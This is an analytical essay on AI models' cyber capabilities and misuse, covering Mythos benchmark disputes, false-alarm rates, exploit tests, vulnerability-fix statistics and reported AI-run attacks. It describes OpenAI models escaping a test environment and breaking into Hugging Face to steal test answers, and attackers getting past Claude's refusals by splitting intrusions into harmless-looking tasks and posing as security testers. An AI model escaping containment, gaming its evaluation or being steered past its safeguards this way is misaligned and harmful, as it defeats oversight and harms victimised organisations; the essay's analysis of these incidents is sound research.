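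In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE isolated the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and gave it to eight small or cheap models. AISLE told the models what the function did and which value came from the network. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The flaw was a textbook mistake in which the program copies more incoming data than it has room for.

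The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. To find it, a model has to detect that a number far outside the normal range can make two contradictory comparisons both true. AISLE's prompts often included hints, such as to consider how numbers wrap around when they get too large. Even so, only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another recovered part of it. One that had done well on FreeBSD classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

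After AISLE published these results, Chase Brower, an X user, reported that one of the models still flagged a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after it was fixed. AISLE then tested six of the models on the fixed function three times each, and a seventh once.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on the repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 0 of 3 | A+ |
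| Kimi K2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | A- |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 1 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 3 of 3 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 3 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 1 of 3 | F |

The six models with three runs each raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs. The seventh model raised one in its single run, bringing the total to 13 in 19. Most of the false alarms were based on the claim that a certain length could be negative, which is impossible in that program.

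Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve if they had to search a whole codebase without hints, and he says he isn't denying that Mythos is very capable. He argues that the value lies in the system around the model, which selects the code to examine and checks the model's findings, and that Anthropic exaggerated how much depends on having one exclusive model.

He has a point about the system, because Anthropic used one too. Its researchers had Mythos rank the files in each program by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started a separate run on each promising file. So Mythos did not search all of FreeBSD at once. But a file is much longer than a function, Mythos did the ranking itself, and its instructions were essentially to find a vulnerability.

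Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning products, later tried something closer to this by asking several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep showed them the right function. AISLE did later rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models inside a fuller system, but it has not claimed to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. The evidence therefore supports the claim that cheap models can often recognize an ordinary flaw once something else has located the relevant code, which is narrower than the claim Marcus and Newport took from it.

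AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their answers were fluent, and some proposed plausible ways around the main obstacle, but none found the method Mythos had used. Nobody tested these ideas, so the experiment can't show that a small model could write a working exploit. Fort himself suggests that models like Mythos may have a real lead in writing exploits.

### Ten real flaws and 6,660 false alarms

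A false-alarm rate of two in three would make a model useless for searching a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a real flaw. A model that catches all 10 and wrongly flags two-thirds of the other 9,990 raises 6,660 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in 667 is real. If a programmer spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding the 10 real flaws takes more than 1,100 hours.

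The two-thirds figure comes from a single, unrepresentative function. Recently repaired code still looks a lot like flawed code, and Fort suspects that the prompt pushed the models to find something. Ordinary functions would probably produce fewer false alarms, but the rate would have to fall to 0.1% before false alarms no longer outnumbered real flaws. At 10%, the model would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for 10 real finds, and at 1% it would raise about 100.

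GPT-OSS-120b gave three correct answers out of three on the repaired code, but this is very weak evidence that it avoids false alarms, since a model that raised them 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all three right. It also failed another of AISLE's tests by mistaking harmless code for dangerous code. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, because three of the six models gave the same wrong answer every time.

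Running the program helps show whether a reported flaw is real. For flaws in how a program handles memory, Address Sanitizer reports any illegal access as it happens. If a model can produce an input that triggers the tool, the flaw is real, and software can discard the other reports before a person sees them. Carlini and colleagues say that when they used this method with Opus 4.6, all 112 reports they sent to Firefox were real.

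This weakens Schneier's objection for memory flaws, because the model's unfiltered output matters less if a tool can filter it automatically and cheaply. The objection remains almost as strong for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. A program with that kind of flaw runs as written and never crashes, so the tool has nothing to report. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their nearly perfect check is unavailable in these cases.

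False alarms are also a bigger nuisance to defenders than to attackers. The volunteer who maintains a program has to read every report that might be serious, while an attacker can test possible flaws on his own copy of the software and stop at the first one that works.

### Later tests of finding and exploiting

Independent results came within weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

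These results answer part of Khlaaf's complaint, since the institute is a government body and used its own tests. They don't show that Mythos could break into a well-run company. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in.

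*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on two tests of exploit writing, which two academic groups published in May. Both tests use flaws that developers have since patched, and the model is told what the flaw is, so they measure exploiting flaws rather than finding them. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, gives the model two hours for each, and in its basic version switches off some security defenses. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' programs in Chrome, and leaves V8's own sandbox on.

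With the earlier figures, that makes six comparisons between the two Claude models.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark Newport cited | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Milder crashes found in open-source programs (about 7,000 starting points) | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 16 | 22 |
| Firefox exploits, browser sandbox off | 2 | 181 |
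| ExploitGym exploits, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Mythos did about 1.2 to 2.4 times as well as Opus 4.6 on the first three measures, and at least ten times as well on the three that required a finished exploit. Newport's argument from continuity is therefore reasonable for finding flaws but wrong for exploiting them. He happened to choose the measure with the smallest gap. His suggestion that Anthropic had merely tuned Opus 4.6 for a few benchmarks also looks wrong, because ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out after Mythos did.

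ExploitBench also makes much of Marcus's objection about the sandbox out of date. No other model produced a full exploit under the same conditions, and the only rival on the leaderboard with any had two, which it produced using its own proprietary software. Part of the objection still holds, because V8's sandbox is only an inner barrier, and a model that gets past it controls roughly one browser tab. The outer barrier, which protects the rest of the computer, was missing from the Firefox test and was not part of this one. Anthropic says Mythos has escaped the outer barrier too, but in April the company withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

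Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. For ExploitBench, it gave the records to the academics, who checked them, and a program did the scoring. This evidence is not fully independent, but it is far better than the hashes.

In June, Schneier (2026) went further than he had in April. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, but he gave no new evidence. In the same post he complained that Anthropic was refusing to release its data. Without that data, he had no more basis for his denial than reporters had for their praise. The crash counts are evidence against his claim, though they come from Anthropic.

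His doubt that Mythos was unique had better support. The AI Security Institute soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level on its cyber tests, according to the technology site NovaKnown. By mid-May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos, which was ahead again, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

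Cooling Tower simulates a network that runs industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos had never completed it. Schneier and Lie had predicted that models would be weakest on unusual software, such as industrial controls and medical devices, because they had seen so little of it in training. The later version's result counts somewhat against that prediction. But the first version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the simulation, so it is unclear how much the later one had to know about industrial systems. Schneier and Lie also warned that someone who already understands such a system could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and the new result does not weaken that warning.

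### Found, checked and fixed

Project Glasswing has produced a different kind of evidence, because the people who receive its reports have to decide whether the flaws are real. Anthropic published its first figures for open-source software in May 2026, and by November it had a public dashboard that also counts flaws its other models found (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
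| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 serious ones | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 of those | 629 |

The May figures for reports and fixes come from Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The two columns aren't exactly comparable because the May checks covered only flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, while the November checks cover all flaws.

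Confirmation rates above 90% imply far fewer false alarms than 6,660 for 10 real finds. At 94.2%, 10 real finds would come with fewer than one false alarm. These rates are the best reply so far to Schneier and Khlaaf, but not quite the number they asked for. Anthropic's models had already filtered the candidates before outside firms checked them, and by November the firms had checked only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives.

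Anthropic's "true positives" also include flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, as long as the outside firm judged them real. In May the firms confirmed only 62.4% of the supposedly serious flaws as both real and serious. Anthropic says on the dashboard that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project and found 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects. Entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates outnumbered the fixed ones, so VulnCheck questioned the confirmation rate. It also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of Mythos's five findings about curl, three were false, one was a harmless bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

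Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but curl is a useful case because many people and AI tools had already searched it. AISLE alone had five entries for curl in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The fewer real flaws a program has left, the larger the share of false alarms among a model's reports, even if the model works as well as before. So a high confirmation rate across hundreds of neglected projects and a low one on curl can both be accurate.

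Mozilla's experience was much better. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* describes a single collaboration that found more than ten times as many flaws as the 22 Opus 4.6 had found earlier in the year. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, Mozilla credits the increase both to better models and to its own improved methods for directing them and filtering their output, which is roughly what Fort would have predicted. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* adds that few of the 271 appeared in the public catalogue, and that Mozilla had not said how severe they were. Many may have been minor, or in places that no attacker could reach.

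Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy" about a project that found so many flaws and fixed almost none. The proportion fixed has hardly changed since then. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by May and about 12% of all reported flaws by November. But the most likely explanation is that many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, who have to reproduce each flaw, write a fix and make sure that the fix breaks nothing else. Techzine reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

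People who work in security had expected AI to find software flaws. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis from May, quotes an unnamed researcher with early access to Mythos who said that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. The difficulty was confirming and fixing them. Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers had overreacted. A former FBI official said most attackers were doing well without AI.

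The same researcher did say that Mythos found more with a weaker prompt than earlier models had, which lowered the barrier to entry. For misuse, this may matter more than the number of flaws. Mythos saves some time for experts who can already get results from older models, but it may give other people an ability they never had. The only evidence on that point in Anthropic's April announcement was a story about untrained engineers. A controlled trial like those in biology would be much stronger evidence.

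### If cheap models are just as good

If Marcus and Fort are right that cheap, downloadable models can do most of what Mythos does, then Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos did little to protect the world. But the capability would also already be on thousands of computers, outside any company's control. By the marginal-risk test, Mythos would add little risk because the existing risk is higher than people thought.

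Marcus told his readers there was no need to panic "just yet". His first reason supports that advice, because ordinary users are safe for now if the exploits work only on a browser without its defenses. His second reason does not, because a skeptic who uses AISLE's experiment to show that Mythos is nothing special has to accept that any danger in finding flaws has already spread. Schneier accepted this. He wrote that the problem wasn't with Mythos Preview and told people to prepare for many attackers whose abilities far exceed their skills.

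Both conclusions depend on how good the cheap models are, which varies by task. They can recognize an ordinary flaw in a short piece of code, so withholding Mythos does little to stop attackers who already know where to look. AISLE's experiment did not show them writing finished exploits. In May Mythos beat every other model on both academic tests of that skill, although on ExploitGym one other model could also write exploits fairly often for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Withholding Mythos therefore probably did delay attackers' use of AI to write exploits somewhat. Schneier made a similar distinction in April, when he noted that defenders have an advantage as long as finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier than finding and exploiting it. He expected the advantage to shrink.

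The restriction on access to Mythos was never going to last long. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at its level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or as early as November. Anthropic was also widening access itself, and in June its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more member organizations. The Next Web reports that a group of unauthorized users had already got around the original restriction on the day Mythos Preview was announced, by guessing the model's web address through a contractor's system.

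LeCun objects to restrictions of this kind on principle. When the US government blocked foreigners from using two later Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, he compared the decision to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He accepted safety measures but not "blocking the spread of knowledge". The comparison fits a model that explains code fairly well, but it fits less well when a model produces a finished exploit, because the user can then break into a computer without learning anything.

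Mozilla's reason for optimism is more practical. Holley, who wrote about the 271 flaws for Mozilla, argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they could spend months of expensive labor looking for a single flaw. If AI makes finding flaws cheap for everyone, Mozilla can find them first and the attacker's work is wasted. This is plausible for Firefox, which has a paid security team and updates itself on most users' computers, but much less so for a project whose maintainers have asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. By November, those maintainers and others like them had more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known fix, and an attacker with a good enough model could find some of them.

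## Reported AI-run cyberattacks and the doubts about them

Tests on practice networks show what a model can do, but not how much it helps criminals and spies. Most of the evidence on real attacks comes from companies that sell AI or security products, and attackers rarely explain their methods.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

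Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, none of which looked malicious by itself. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

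Claude was also unreliable. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided the work between Claude and people, which is different from uplift. A conventional network scanner also does nearly all of its work without a person. To measure uplift, Anthropic would have needed to know how many of the 30 organizations the group could have broken into without Claude, and at what cost.

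### Nothing for outsiders to check

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that a threat report normally includes so that other organizations can look for them on their own systems. The Stack quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who wrote that the paper "smells like bullshit" and that very little in it was verifiable. Anthropic had not named the victims or the attackers' tools, or explained how it had traced the attack to China. The Stack contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity on another group, which Volexity believed was using language models. Volexity published its indicators and acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI.

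Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account without indicators, though it may still be true. Anthropic says it notified affected organizations and the authorities, so the people who most needed the details may have had them. An earlier claim by the company gave everyone else some reason for caution. In 2024 its head of security said that Claude Opus could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting", but the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in the published example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

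A weaker objection came from Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group. He refused to believe that attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, but he seems to have been thinking of the figure for Claude's share of the work. Anthropic did not say how often Claude obeyed or succeeded, and its remarks about invented results suggest that failures were common.

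*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent researchers found agents little better at automating attacks than hacking tools that have existed for decades. It quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic partly agrees, since it says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the group's own contribution was to connect them. But a traditional toolkit needs an operator who knows which tool to run next and what the output means. If Claude could do this even moderately well, it replaced some of the skilled labor that those toolkits require.

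The article also treats a few successes among dozens of targets as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Whether it is depends on how much human time each failed attempt takes. In Anthropic's two worked examples, a person spent at most 10 minutes on the break-in and 20 on the theft of data. At half an hour per target, 30 targets would take 15 hours of human time, little enough that a group could tolerate many failures. That estimate excludes the time needed to build the framework, though, and Anthropic may have picked favorable examples.

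LeCun, then still at Meta, dismissed the whole account. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to it by calling for regulation, LeCun told him that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies". According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought the aim was to shut out open-source competitors. His remarks quoted in the press challenge Anthropic's motives but don't identify an error in the report.

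### What later reports confirmed

MITRE, a nonprofit, has added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods and describes the group as "likely China nexus". The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. No outsider appears to have published forensic evidence from the victims either, so the question of how autonomous the operation was remains open. Experts disagreed about this at the time, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

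Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers more operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, the method documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. The attackers' AI agents monitored whether security products detected their malware and modified the malware when they did. Anthropic named the malware, included a section of indicators, and cited a July 2026 Microsoft report that described one of the group's methods, which answers much of the 2025 complaint. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but Anthropic remains the main source on how much of the work AI did.

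In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work in part of that operation, which lasted about 34 hours.

These cases make the 2025 account more plausible, but they can't show what happened in 2025, when the models were weaker. Anthropic also says it chose the cases because they were notable, not typical, so they are evidence that such attacks occur but not of how common they are.

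### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21. According to Carrier Management (2026), the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant them to stay in an isolated environment, and Bloomberg reported that the attack took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

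No person intended this attack, so it was not misuse, but it is relevant to misuse because the models completed an attack of many steps without human direction, which skeptics had said in 2025 that agents could not do. The evidence is also better than in the espionage case, since the victim has been publicly identified and has described how it defended itself. However, the comparison with weeks of human work is only an estimate, and ordinary criminals don't have an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

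Many people were unimpressed. The journalist Casey Newton described their reactions in his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*, where he also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He was answering users of the social network Bluesky, whose arguments are not necessarily the best a skeptic could make.

One user called the story a marketing pitch for OpenAI's models. Newton found this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up involving law enforcement. He conceded that a company might try to present a security failure as proof of its product's power, but doubted that this would outweigh the harm of seeming unable to control the product. A company's wish to look powerful may be a reason to distrust its description of an attack, but Newton is right that the marketing theory explains very little here, because another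 company had to deal with the attack.

Another user objected that a statistical system has no intent and that "the only intent comes from the prompt". Newton replied that developers can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't make misuse less of a concern, because a criminal can write the prompt.

A third user said that the models were not sentient and had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answered that a company has little reason to care whether a model stealing its data is sentient or where it learned the behavior. He added that if fiction about rogue AI makes models behave like rogue AI, that is a reason to worry more.

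Newton went too far when he suggested that the attack seemed to meet OpenAI's own definition of a "critical" cyber capability because the models had found and used a previously unknown flaw. The definition he quotes requires a model to develop such exploits, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems, and one successful intrusion doesn't establish that a model can do this.

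### What criminals use AI for

In May 2026, Google reported what it called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and was written in a textbook style. The group had planned to use the exploit widely, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw.

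Both sides can cite this case. AI had helped criminals find and exploit a previously unreported flaw, something Kapoor and colleagues had seen no evidence of in 2024. But the criminals were already experienced. Google said the group had a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation, according to The Next Web.

A larger sample comes from accounts that Anthropic banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real attacks involving AI with MITRE's catalogue of methods. The sample included 832 accounts, of which 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

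That percentage covers only people whom Anthropic had already caught doing something malicious, so it leaves out those it failed to catch, who may be the most careful attackers. It also doesn't show what share of all criminals use AI, how many of the 560 programs worked, or whether their creators could have written or bought similar malware without AI.

Much of the AI-written attack code that people publish is useless. VulnCheck (2026) collected more than 14,000 exploits for flaws recorded in 2025 and attributed part of the increase in exploits to AI-written code, much of which did not work or was fake. In August, Peterson (2026) reported in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits had become common for prominent flaws. He was reviewing publicly posted code, though, and a competent criminal has little reason to publish a working exploit.

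### Twice as many flaws, but not twice as many exploited

Skeptics can also point to figures for the whole software industry. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Yet VulnCheck, which catalogues flaws that attackers have used, found that the exploited share stayed near 1.4%.

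Even if attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, defenders have more exploited flaws to deal with as the total grows. At a share of 1.4%, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws would raise the number exploited from 700 to 1,400.

VulnCheck's own counts do not show a doubling, because the share was higher in 2025.

| Period | Recorded flaws | Newly exploited flaws | Exploited as a share of recorded |
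|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| January 1 to November 13, 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

The 884 figure comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and the 495 figure comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The remaining 2025 and November figures come from KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German article that repeats VulnCheck's latest numbers from The Register and takes the 2025 total from another tracker.

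By mid-November, recorded flaws had reached 2.1 times their 2025 total, and exploited flaws about 1.5 times theirs. At the same average pace, they would reach 2.4 and 1.8 times their 2025 totals by the end of December.

The November count of exploited flaws may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Garrity found 495 in six months. To reach 1,363 by November 13, attackers would have had to start exploiting roughly 195 flaws a month from July onward, up from about 83. Exploitation may have surged, or the 1,363 may include entries that the earlier count left out. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had counted only 674 in the first eight months of the year.

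The figures for the first half of 2026 are firmer and show a much smaller rise. Garrity reports 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. His figures imply about 450 exploited flaws in the second half of 2025 and 434 in the first half, so the total for the first half of 2026 was about 14% higher than a year earlier. The share of recorded flaws that were exploited was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023.

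The share is an odd measure because it compares all the flaws that attackers were first seen using in a period, some of them years old, with the flaws recorded in that period. Only about 1% of the flaws recorded in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year. The share also falls whenever AI finds thousands of minor flaws that no attacker would want, even if attackers are as busy as before. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organizations can now register flaws, which raises the number recorded but not the number exploited.

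Google counts exploited flaws more narrowly and found a steeper rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August, when attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives the monthly averages as 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026. The article's subheading calls this a rise of almost 100%, but it is about 70%.

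Exploited zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11. If Google's total includes zero-days, other exploited flaws nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google says it is possible that attackers are using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw, and then attacking computers whose owners haven't updated.

The same data include a flaw that an AI research agent found in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so by the seventh day. So defenders who use AI to find flaws can give attackers more flaws to exploit, even if the attackers use no AI.

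Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He concluded that the claims about AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped and that its impact was "real but modest". That is reasonable for flaws that researchers have reported, but his data are much weaker evidence about attackers' use of AI, because criminals don't credit their tools the way researchers do when they report a flaw. If an attacker used a model to exploit an old flaw found by a person, it would count as an ordinary case.

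### Real uplift or ordinary crime with a new tool

Criminals now use AI for many of the same reasons as other people who work with computers. Their use of it in an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack depended on AI, and it doesn't prove that AI has increased cyberattacks.

A rise in attacks would be a better sign, but it should be measured by counting victims rather than flaws, since attackers can use one flaw against ten organizations or ten thousand. Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is tracking them. Garrity attributes much of the increase since 2024 to security companies that began registering large numbers of flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress.

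The skill of the attackers matters more for the argument about misuse. If AI lets new people carry out attacks, some campaigns should come from people with no history of comparable work. Anthropic says this is happening. It describes a hacktivist and several individual criminals who sustained campaigns that it thinks would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's cases include an exploit-writing operation run by Chinese undergraduates. But the best-documented attackers in these reports are experienced, such as Russian spies, ShinyHunters and the group that Google caught. AI may mainly save them labor. That is also uplift, since a team that can attack 20 targets at once instead of 5 does more damage, but it doesn't show that beginners have become dangerous.

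Several measures suggest that attackers are getting faster, but they don't establish that AI is the cause. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Garrity's median, from the recording of a flaw to the first evidence of exploitation, fell from 120 days to 80. The two can't be measuring the same thing. In Garrity's data, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, as in the previous two years, so the fastest attacks do not explain the shorter median. CrowdStrike, another security company, measures the time criminals need to spread from the first computer they enter. Its average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, according to TechInformed. All three figures could have fallen because of AI, better conventional tools or a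 change in which attacks the companies see.

Data on losses would show whether AI's role in these attacks matters to victims. AI might double the number of attempted intrusions but add little harm because defenders stop nearly all the extra ones, or it might add harm without more attempts by helping criminals find more valuable data once they are inside. Anthropic describes the ShinyHunters breaches in terabytes and numbers of stolen records, which are hard to convert into harm. Some costs also arise without an attack. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

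Even good figures on all four would leave the cause uncertain, because nobody can observe the same criminal with and without AI. A controlled experiment could test AI's effect by randomly assigning people to attack a practice network with either conventional hacking tools and web search, or the same tools plus a current model. Researchers would record who gets in, how long it takes and whether they set off an alarm. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second succeeded, a study of about 160 people, split evenly, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The laboratory trial in biology was close to that size.

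Such a study must include the conventional tools, because Beaumont's complaint was that AI adds little to the toolkits attackers already have. Comparing AI with no tools at all would not test that. Including both beginners and professionals would also show whether AI enables new attackers or speeds up existing ones, which the threat reports cannot reliably establish. Defenders should monitor the practice network too, because an agent that sends several requests a second may be caught as quickly as it gets in.

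## Restricting models or strengthening defenses

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about misuse before anyone runs that experiment. One option is to limit who can obtain capable models, for example by licensing developers, controlling exports or banning open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, and they oppose most of it. They would rather build resilience, so that society can better withstand attacks of any kind.

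### What a model can't know about its user

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from their phishing example that refusals can't be the main defense against misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets a million requests a day for persuasive business emails, and that 1,000 come from fraudsters who word them just as a marketing department would. If the model refuses one request in ten, it stops 100 fraudsters and turns away 99,900 honest users. Refusing more or fewer requests doesn't help, because the model still turns away 999 honest users for every fraudster it stops.

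An email provider has more information than the model does. For example, it can see that an account created yesterday has sent the same message to 4,000 people, or that a link leads to an imitation of a bank's login page.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving a model more context, such as the user's search history. They argue that this would violate least privilege, the security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would expose private data to theft. They don't object to training models to refuse, which they think deters casual abusers, but they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

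Model refusals can hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyze the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to Aspen Digital, a policy program of the Aspen Institute. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

The argument about context is weaker when a request would be dangerous from almost anyone. Few people need detailed help growing a pandemic virus, and most of those who do work at institutions that can vouch for them, so refusing everyone else blocks little legitimate work. Developers can also ask who the user is. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the companies' best models for writing exploits.

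A developer can also watch what an account does over time. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 got past Claude's refusals by dividing their attacks into harmless-looking tasks, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Anthropic still noticed the campaign, which it could not have done if the spies had been running the model on their own computers. So even if refusals are a weak defense, a developer can catch some misuse by keeping control of the model.

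### Filters, patches and controlled materials

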